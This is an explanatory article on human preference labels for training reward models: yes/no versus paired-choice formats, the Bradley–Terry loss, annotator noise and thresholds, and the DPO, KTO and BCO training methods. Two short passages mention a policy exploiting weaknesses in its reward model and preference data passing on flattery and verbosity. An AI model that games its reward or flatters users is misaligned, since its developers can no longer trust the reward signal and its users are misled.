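# Yes/no and paired-choice questions for human preference labels: formats, annotator consistency and effects on reward models

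## What is a preference label, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The trained model can imitate almost any kind of document but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. To turn it into an assistant, developers need a measure of which answers are good, and for much of what people ask a chatbot, nobody can write that measure as a formula. Developers therefore ask people to judge the model's answers. Each of these people is called an *annotator* and may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user. One recorded judgement is a *preference label*. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many thousands of these labels to score any answer. The developers then train the language model, now called the *policy*, to write answers that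 score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The method took its present form in work on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of the robots and games, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for training the system. Five years later, OpenAI applied the same method to written instructions and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

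### From one judgement to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer (A) to the Zuma answer (B).

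The training file needs only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A dataset may have other columns, and PRISM, for example, keeps track of its users, but the standard fitting step ignores who made the choice, how long they took and whether it was easy.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected their judgements on roughly 33,000 prompts. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Each ranking gives a preference for every pair of answers in it, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model began as a copy of a language model that had already learned from human-written examples. The researchers removed its last layer, which predicts words, and trained it to output a single number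 for a prompt and an answer together. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are so similar. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one training step prevented this.

Annotators take no part in the last stage. The policy generates answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of producing better answers.

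*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy on the stored pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model, and makes its largest corrections on pairs the policy ranks wrongly. It uses the change in an answer's log-probability as the answer's score, so it relies on the same statistical assumption about annotators as an ordinary reward model.

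### The question formats

An annotator looking at the South African example could face any of six questions.

| Format | The question | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no on one answer | Is answer A good? | Yes, no (or thumbs up, thumbs down) |
| Yes/no on one stated criterion | Does answer A name the current president? | Yes, no |
| Forced choice | Which is better, A or B? | A, B |
| Choice with a tie | Which is better, A or B? | A, about the same, B |
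| Choice with a strength scale | Which is better, and by how much? | A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better |
| Numerical rating | How good is answer A, from 1 to 5? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

When two answers differ this much, the format hardly matters, because A wins whichever question is asked. Now suppose a third model had replied with only Ramaphosa's name, and call that answer C. A and C both meet the stated criterion, so both would probably get a thumbs up, depending on the annotator's threshold (how good an answer must be before that person says yes). A forced choice between them produces a winner even if the annotator sees no meaningful difference, while a tie option lets the annotator decline to pick one.

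All of these formats are in use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes thumbs up and down as one of the most common ways to gather feedback from a live product. Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models, lets them choose a tie. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale of preference strength with no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people could not compare. InstructGPT's contractors rated each answer overall from 1 to 7 and also judged it on eleven yes/no criteria, including whether it contained made-up information and whether it gave harmful advice.

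Much of that detail never reaches the reward model. Anthropic reduced answers on its eight-point scale to a winner and a loser before training. Developers often convert ratings to paired choices too, for example by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random. Lambert writes in *Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides, that almost everyone trains on winners and losers and keeps the ratings separately. The format therefore affects both what the annotator records and how much of it remains after conversion.

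### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from winners and losers to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. Give each answer a score r. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r_A − r_B is the *reward gap*. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

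Training runs the formula backwards. The labels are known and the scores are not, so the reward model adjusts its scores until the labels it saw become as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, which implies a probability of about 0.73 that the annotator chooses A. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Less probable labels produce larger corrections, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome. It is 0.27 when the annotator chooses A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 when the annotator chooses B, which narrows it.

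These pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap widens until something else in training stops it. Under this model, how often annotators disagree determines the size of the reward gap. When a pair has only one label, the network has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs in the data.

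The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes neither the predicted choice nor the loss. Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give A a 73% chance of being chosen, and so do scores of 12 and 11 or −3 and −4. This matters for the choice of question format because paired choices cannot show whether A and B are both excellent or both dreadful. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. In practice a single network scores every prompt, so its scores do come out at some level, but the labels don't determine that level.

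The missing level is harmless for training the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy under the usual drift penalty, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Developers therefore pick a convenient zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI shifted its scores so that the example answers its contractors wrote averaged 0. But the missing level matters when someone wants to know whether an answer is good enough to show a user. A yes/no label carries information about that, though it also depends on the annotator's threshold.

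### Three things called noise

Writers on preference data use the word "noise" for at least three different things.

One kind of labelling error is the slip, where an annotator knows that Zuma has gone and prefers A but clicks B, and would take the label back if shown it afterwards. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account well for slips, because its error probability shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows, whereas a tired person can click the wrong button on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so the *flip rate*, the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of what it should be, is 5% on easy pairs. At a reward gap of 5, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses the better clip is 99.3% under the plain formula and 94.4% with the allowance for slips.

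A near-indifferent choice looks the same in the data but has a quite different cause. An annotator comparing A with C, which gives only Ramaphosa's name, may barely care about A's added caveat and choose A on Monday and C on Thursday without making a mistake on either day. Lambert reproduces a real case in which ChatGPT offered him two replies side by side, so close in content that a choice between them could hardly mean much. The Bradley–Terry model works best in cases like these, where labels should vary. A score gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 52.5% chance of being chosen.

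Annotators also disagree because they hold different opinions. One values the caveat because governments change, while another thinks it is padding, and each would give the same answer again next week. Suppose half of all annotators see a reward gap of 2 in favour of A and the other half see a gap of 2 in favour of C. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time, so the pooled figure is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, the same as if every annotator were indifferent. Training then doesn't push the policy towards either response, even though all the annotators hold fairly firm views.

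Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard model's unstated assumption that all annotators share one set of preferences, when in fact they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common fix gives each annotator a reliability factor that multiplies the reward gap. On a pair with a gap of 1, someone with a factor of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and someone with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This is a sensible way to model carelessness, but it works poorly for two careful people who want opposite things, because only a negative factor fits the dissenter, and that treats the dissenter as reliably wrong.

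A single label doesn't show which of these causes produced it, and developers have often not checked. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing in mental health, cites a review of the major RLHF papers, most of whose methodology sections gave no figures for agreement between annotators.

### Human labels in 2026

Developers now have two cheaper sources of feedback. For some tasks, a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests. Such a program could confirm that an answer names Ramaphosa, but not whether the caveat is welcome. For questions like that, a developer can ask another language model to compare the answers, sometimes using a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. More recently, developers have also had models write a separate list of criteria for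 each prompt and score answers against it.

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias, because an AI judge is consistent but repeats its errors throughout the dataset. Human labels may be less unbiased than this suggests, since Lambert also lists verbosity and flattery among the faults that preference data can pass on to a model.

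People are still part of the process. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most model providers as relying heavily on RLHF and disclosing little about how they carry it out. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference labels roughly as good as human ones, while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He considers people essential for establishing correct answers in the first place and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Outsiders can do little to check the laboratories' view because, by Lambert's account, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it as of 2026.

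## Is it better to ask "is this good?" or "which is better?"

Asking people to choose between two answers is usually the safer way to find out which they prefer, because it removes the effect of differences in how strict annotators are. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is good enough to use has to ask about that answer on its own. There is much weaker evidence that people compare two answers more reliably than they judge one, although developers tend to assume they do.

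### How strictness distorts yes/no labels

An annotator who answers "is this good?" has to decide how good is good enough. Suppose each annotator has a threshold t, measured on the same scale as the answer's score r. A simple model of the yes/no label is then

P(yes) = σ(r − t),

where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. An answer that sits exactly at the threshold gets a yes half the time, and better answers get a yes more often.

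Suppose answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0. A strict annotator has a threshold of 2 and a lenient one a threshold of −1.

| Annotator | Says yes to A | Says yes to B | Picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (t = 2) | 27% | 12% | 73% |
| Lenient (t = −1) | 88% | 73% | 73% |

The strict and lenient annotators are both more likely to approve of A than of B. But if the strict one sees only A and the lenient one sees only B, A gets a yes 27% of the time and B 73%, so B looks much better. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

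In a paired choice, the annotator compares how far each answer lies above or below the same threshold:

(r_A − t) − (r_B − t) = r_A − r_B.

The threshold cancels, which leaves the reward gap. Here the gap is 1, so both annotators pick A 73% of the time.

The distortion in the yes/no labels comes from who judged which answer, which a developer can often control. If each answer goes to an annotator picked at random from an even mix of strict and lenient people, A gets a yes 57% of the time and B 43%, which ranks them correctly. Another option is to have the same person judge both answers separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the strict annotator says yes only to A on 24% of pairs and yes only to B on 9%. A therefore wins 73% of the pairs on which the verdicts differ, the same share as in a paired choice, and this holds whatever the annotator's threshold. But this annotator gives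 both answers the same verdict on the remaining 68% of pairs, so those labels don't show which answer is better.

Annotators can use the same rating scale very differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. If scores of 4 and 5 were counted as "yes" and the rest as "no", an item's label could easily depend on who judged it.

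### The same problem in the study of perception

Psychologists who study the senses faced this problem before chatbots existed. In a *yes/no task*, a person hears a burst of noise and says whether it contained a faint tone. In a *two-alternative forced-choice task*, the person hears two bursts and says which one contained the tone. Signal detection theory, which electrical engineers developed in the early 1950s, separates how well someone can detect the tone from how willing they are to say yes. Psychologists call that willingness the *criterion*, and it corresponds to an annotator's threshold.

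The formula is nearly the same too. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, model the chance of a yes as G(d′ − λ), where d′ measures how clearly the signal stands out for that person, λ is the criterion and G is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape very close to the logistic. They illustrate it with three criteria that lead a person to report a signal on 2.5%, 10% or 40% of the trials that have none. For a signal with a d′ of 1, the formula gives yes rates of 17%, 39% and 77%. Anyone who looked only at those rates would wrongly conclude that three equally sensitive people differed greatly in sensitivity.

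Lesmes and colleagues report that most laboratories prefer forced choice for this reason, even though it is less efficient at finding the faintest signal a person can detect. For the same number of trials, estimates from yes/no tasks vary only a quarter to a half as much. People who detect nothing in a forced-choice task still guess right half the time, so researchers learn little from their answers to faint signals. Lesmes and colleagues instead keep the yes/no question and estimate each person's criterion alongside their sensitivity, partly from how often they say yes when there is little or no signal. About 25 trials are enough for a reasonable estimate. However, Düvel and Kopiez (2022) note in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* that forced choice needs slightly fewer participants when researchers only want to know whether people can tell two things apart at all.

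Language judgements show the same bias. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* describes some people who are reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable and others who reject sentences readily. Forced choice doesn't remove every bias. Some people favour one position, and *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* cites an old finding that people tended to avoid the position where they had just been correct. Randomising the order stops such habits from favouring one option overall, but the habits still add errors.

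In a hearing test, the listener's threshold for saying "yes" is only a nuisance, because the tone was either there or it wasn't. But a chatbot's users also have thresholds for what counts as a good answer, and developers may want to know how often an answer meets them.

### What a paired choice leaves out

Paired choices reveal only the difference in reward between two answers, so unlike yes/no labels, they can't show that both are bad. If A and B in the worked example scored −4 and −5, even the lenient annotator would say yes to A only 5% of the time.

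Developers can get around this by asking both questions. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes using this method to compare finished models. Annotators first scored each of two answers from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), with the option to label common faults, and then said which answer they preferred. If both answers score 1, developers can tell that both are bad, whichever one is preferred. This method adds two judgements per pair.

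A paired choice also needs two answers to the same prompt. A chatbot user normally sees one reply, and a thumbs down on it is a usable label (the next section explains how a reward model can learn from it). To get a paired choice, the developer has to generate a second reply and persuade the user to read both.

Putting two answers side by side also draws attention to the differences between them, including ones that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with language models as judges. Their prompts included formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a set number of paragraphs, and they told the judges to consider only whether the answers followed those instructions. They then rewrote some answers to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering without changing how well the answers followed the instructions.

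When both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them identical single-answer scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. In paired choice, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although a tie was allowed and correct. The researchers also paired a correct answer with one that broke some of its three instructions. When the faulty answer sounded more assertive, the judges picked the correct one much less often in paired choice, especially if the faulty one broke only one or two instructions. Single-answer scoring stayed about as accurate. In a test on open-ended questions, restyling the losing answer reversed about 35% of paired choices and 9% of the rankings from single scores.

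These results are a reason for caution about paired choice, but they may not carry over to people. Tripathi and colleagues used four open models as judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and didn't run the same test on human annotators.

### Do the two questions give the same ranking?

Under the threshold model, answers to both questions depend on the same score r. A 1971 study of gambling by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave psychologists reason to doubt this. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In this pattern, called a *preference reversal*, people rank the same two options differently when they choose between them than when they rate each one.

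A common explanation for these reversals is that asking for a price, which is an amount of money, makes people think about the size of the prize. A threshold can't explain them, because a stingy person would put a lower price on both bets and leave their order unchanged. Random error is also a poor explanation, because the reversals ran mostly in one direction. The form of the question could similarly affect what annotators think about when they judge chatbot answers. "Is this good?" may lead them to check the answer against the prompt, while "which is better?" may lead them to look for a difference between the answers.

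Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such a mismatch in language-model data. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group of 13 crowd workers rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the answers in each pair and chose the first, the second, or "equal". The researchers then compared these choices with the rankings implied by the ratings. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that ratings and rankings disagree 60% of the time.

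Most of that 60% comes from pairs where one method found a winner and the other called the answers equal, which make up about 45% of all pairs. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both named a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. That is still a lot of disagreement, since coin flips would agree half the time, but it is much less than 60%.

The disagreement might come entirely from differences between annotators, because different people answered the two questions. When all annotators made paired choices, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others. They counted half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the ratings against the paired choices by the same rule gives about 63%. The comparison isn't exact, because the second figure compares two groups' pooled judgements, which should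 be steadier than one person's. Even so, much of the apparent effect of the question could be ordinary disagreement between people.

In the same paper, the researchers also had annotators rate both answers on the seven-point scale while looking at them side by side. The resulting rankings differed from those based on separate ratings for 58% of pairs, almost as often as the paired choices did. This is hard to explain by a simple contrast between rating and choosing. Either seeing the answers together changes people's judgements, whether they rate or choose, or any two rounds of labelling on this material would have differed about this much.

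They also put both questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for 42,000 pairs. Its two sets of labels differed on 58% of pairs, which can't be due to different annotators, but only about 9% were opposite choices. The researchers also recorded "equal" whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers, so many of its ties reflect the order rather than a judgement that the answers were equally good.

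One of the human examples does look like a preference reversal. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on its length and wording, and both answers broke the rules. Two of the three annotators who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the other answer was "kind of boring". The annotators who rated the answers separately gave the longer one 2 out of 7 for breaking almost every rule, and the shorter one 4. Annotators seem to have favored liveliness when comparing and following instructions when rating. The paper's abstract, however, describes an opposite case, in which annotators cared more about accuracy when comparing. A few examples can't show that the question caused the change without a consistent direction across many pairs.

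Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which policy is judged best. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its paired choices. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Human annotators compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When annotators made paired choices, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those selected by the model trained on paired choices won 45.1%. When annotators gave ratings instead, the ratings-trained model did better, improving on unselected answers by 5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the model trained on paired choices.

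The authors conclude that an evaluation favours the policy trained with the same format. The human results support this only for paired choices, where the two policies differed by almost 6 points. Under ratings they differed by 0.7 points, too little to mean much with 553 prompts. The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. It appeared even when both reward models learned from winners and losers, with the ratings converted into pairs first, so the training formula doesn't explain it. In that test, paired-choice evaluation favoured the model trained on real paired choices by 47.3% to 45%, and ratings favoured the other by 46% to 42%. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, and a model that has learned its habits in one format will naturally do well when GPT-3.5 evaluates it in that format. Developers who compare policies should be wary of using only the format that one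 of them was trained on.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

A fairer test has the same people answer both questions about the same material. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, CoMeDi workshop) did this with 33 graduate students. The material was 720 prompts from Anthropic's published preference data, each with two answers. The students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and with the items reshuffled, chose the better of the two answers or said that neither was better. Two students judged each item.

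The students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. They gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when choosing and on 54% when the researchers derived the verdict from ratings. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for ratings. The two students favored opposite winners more often when choosing (19% of pairs) than when rating (14%). The researchers found no evidence that preference labels were of higher quality.

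They also compared each student's ratings with the same student's choices. The two matched on 60% of pairs and gave opposite winners on 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two questions may measure different things. That is possible, but the study doesn't report test–retest agreement, which is how often a student makes the same choice when asked the same question twice. If that figure were also about 60%, changing the question would have made no difference, whereas 90% would mean it made a large difference.

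Other recent tests come from outside chatbot training. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each text in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of aesthetic judgements, compared each annotator's ranking of the items with the group's.

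| Test | Measure of agreement | One at a time | Paired choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, chatbot answers | Kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, aesthetics | Rank correlation with the group | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

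Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Paired choice scores higher in every row, but by at most 0.02 in the first three. The gain is clearer for aesthetic judgements. However, an annotator's ranking may rest on more judgements per item when it comes from paired choices, which alone would make it steadier.

The translation study suggests that seeing two texts together may help more than having to choose between them. When translators marked errors side by side, alpha rose to 0.25 for Chinese to English and to 0.36 for English to German, where it was well above the figure for plain choice. Translators also treated the two texts more evenly. When two translations from Chinese contained the same mistake, the share of cases in which translators marked it the same way in both rose from 24% when they saw the texts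 separately to 67% when they saw them together. Song and colleagues think plain choice did less well because translators had to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, without writing anything down. The main advantage of plain choice was its cost, which they estimate at about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that people judging how well captions matched pictures were faster, and agreed with each other more, when comparing than when rating. The analysis left out pairs that an annotator had rated equally, which should have made the ratings look better by removing the closest calls. But the study had only eight participants.

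So comparison probably produces somewhat more agreement on average, though the gain ranges from almost nothing to moderate depending on the material. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because annotators who are all misled by a confident tone will also agree with each other. None of these human studies tested a plain yes/no question. They compared paired choices with five-point ratings, seven-point ratings or lists of errors, all of which record more detail than a yes/no label. A yes/no label could be less reliable than a rating because it loses that detail, or more reliable because annotators have fewer options to disagree over.

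## How does a reward model learn from thumbs up and thumbs down?

A thumbs up or thumbs down applies to a single answer, so it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares two. Developers can instead train a model to predict the rating. On laboratory data this works almost as well as learning from pairs, and sometimes better, but researchers made most of that data by converting paired choices or scores into yes/no labels. Real thumbs ratings come from the small minority of users who decide to react, and their reasons for reacting affect what the model learns.

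### Predicting the verdict

The simplest method is classification. The reward model gives an answer a score r, and σ(r) is the predicted probability of a thumbs up. The usual loss is *binary cross-entropy*:

loss = −log σ(r) for a thumbs up, and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a thumbs down.

The loss for thumbs up and thumbs down is the Bradley–Terry loss with one answer's score in place of the difference between two answers' scores. The labels therefore set the overall level of the scores, which paired choices do not determine. That level depends partly on how good an answer must be for annotators to give it a thumbs up.

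A thumbs up or thumbs down also depends on the prompt. Suppose users approve of 80% of the birthday poems a chatbot writes and 40% of its answers to tax questions. A classifier can predict many verdicts just by recognising the topic, and learn little about which of two tax answers is better. In a paired choice, both answers share a prompt, so its effect cancels out. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes a similar problem with long conversations. A thumbs up at the end may reflect an earlier reply, or something the user wrote, rather than the latest answer.

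One study used Anthropic's public helpfulness data to measure how much accuracy is lost by training on single answers instead of pairs. It kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap narrowed with more data and became marginal above 100,000 samples. But this was an easy test for the classifier. Each prompt was equally likely to supply a 1 or a 0, so the topic gave no clue to the label. The labels also came from paired choices, so they didn't depend on how strict or lenient each annotator was.

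Classifiers can even perform better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people choose A over B, as long as it ranks the answers correctly. They split each paired choice into two examples, labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and used the classifier's score as the reward. Their experiments covered six language models, two datasets, 5,000 to 40,000 labels, and error rates from 5% to 38%, in more than 12,000 runs. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the researchers knew every answer's "true" score. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to new prompts, and the researchers compared the true scores of those picks.

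The classifiers performed better overall, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley–Terry models performed better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. It's surprising that they didn't outperform the classifiers more often, because the simulated annotator made errors at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. All the reward models were small and used a fixed numerical summary of each text, so the ranking might change for a reward model built by retraining a whole language model.

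Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare answers to different prompts. Reward models trained on these labels were better than those trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt answers were of similar quality. The simulated annotator could make these comparisons because it scores every answer on a single scale. A person would struggle to say whether a birthday poem is better than an explanation of tax bands. Learning from thumbs depends on a similar assumption, that a thumbs up on the poem and a thumbs up on the tax answer mean roughly the same thing.

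### KTO: a reference point and two weights

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to train the policy on yes/no labels without a separate reward model, much as DPO does with pairs. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly.

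As in DPO, an answer's score r is the change in its log-probability since the start of training. KTO subtracts a reference point z from that score and passes the result through the logistic function:

value of a good answer = σ(β(r − z))
value of a bad answer = σ(β(z − r))
loss = λ × (1 − value)

The constant β controls how quickly the value levels off. The weight λ can differ between good and bad examples.

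In theory, z is the policy's average drift from its starting model, measured on the policy's own answers. Generating those answers during training would be slow, so KTO matches each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt and averages the resulting scores, replacing a negative average with zero. If the policy makes all kinds of text more probable, z rises along with r and the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to make good answers more probable relative to everything else. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point z, scores fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, which contains maths word problems, and by 3.6 on BBH, which contains difficult reasoning tasks.

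The two weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. The researchers found by trial that the total weight on good examples should be 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. If there are ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, and each thumbs down has a weight of 1, each thumbs up gets a weight of 10 to 15. They suggest giving bad examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

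KTO handles surprising labels differently from cross-entropy. Suppose an answer with a thumbs up has a very low score, so that β(r − z) is −4. Cross-entropy applied to that number would push it up with a gradient of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. KTO's gradient is only 0.018, against a maximum of 0.25 for an answer at the reference point. This protects the policy from clicks on the wrong button, but the researchers acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

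Cross-entropy and KTO also handle mixed verdicts differently. Cross-entropy training moves an answer's score until it matches the share of annotators who approve. KTO with equal weights and a fixed reference point keeps raising the score of an answer with 60% approval, as it does for one with 95% approval, although the push weakens as the score grows. If each thumbs up carries ten times the weight of a thumbs down, KTO raises an answer's score whenever more than one verdict in eleven is favourable. That is the average approval rate in data with ten thumbs down per thumbs up, so weights that balance the two labels raise the score of any answer with above-average approval.

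Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when people disagree. They prove that DPO's optimal policy can still favour the answer that only a minority preferred, if the starting model strongly favoured it. If 60% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, a typical value, this requires a starting model that gives B about 58 times the probability of A. DPO then makes A more likely relative to B, but not enough for A to become the more likely answer.

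In early tests on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO roughly matched or beat DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. On GSM8K, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40% after DPO. However, the researchers converted all the labels from existing paired choices rather than collecting real thumbs up and thumbs down. KTO assumes that each thumbs up marks a draw from the good answers to a prompt and each thumbs down a draw from the bad ones, so they labeled every winner good and every loser bad. They describe this as naive, since both answers in a pair may be good or both may be bad.

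They did check whether KTO's results depended on the pairs. When they discarded 90% of the good examples, a 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO than with DPO. They also trained Mistral-7B with KTO on one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. Its answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO with all the pairs. Both figures have margins of error of almost 4 points, so KTO held up well with less data, but the result doesn't show that it was better.

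### BCO: from a classifier to the DPO loss

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, offered a mathematical reason why training on single verdicts works. Take a good answer with score r₁ and a bad one with score r₂, both for the same prompt. The cross-entropy losses for the two add up to

log(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)) + e^(−r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the cross-entropy expression without its last two terms. Those terms are always positive, so cross-entropy is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Training that lowers cross-entropy to some value therefore also brings the DPO loss below that value.

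The bound can be very loose, though. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) tightens it by subtracting a constant from every score before computing the loss. The best constant for a single pair is the midpoint between its two scores.

| Scores of the good and bad answer | DPO loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.31 | 4.02 | 0.95 |

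Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels don't come in pairs, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average score of all thumbs-up answers and the average score of all thumbs-down answers, and updates it during training. Because every prompt shares this midpoint, it can't correct for differences between prompts.

The proof also assumes that the good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs up are for writing and most of its thumbs down are for coding. BCO therefore trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a label is a thumbs up, and uses its predictions to reweight the thumbs-down examples. If coding makes up 20% of the prompts with a thumbs up and 80% of those with a thumbs down, and writing makes up the rest, each coding thumbs down gets a weight of 1/4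 and each writing thumbs down gets a weight of 4. This corrects the mix of topics, provided that people who react to a coding answer are no different from people who don't.

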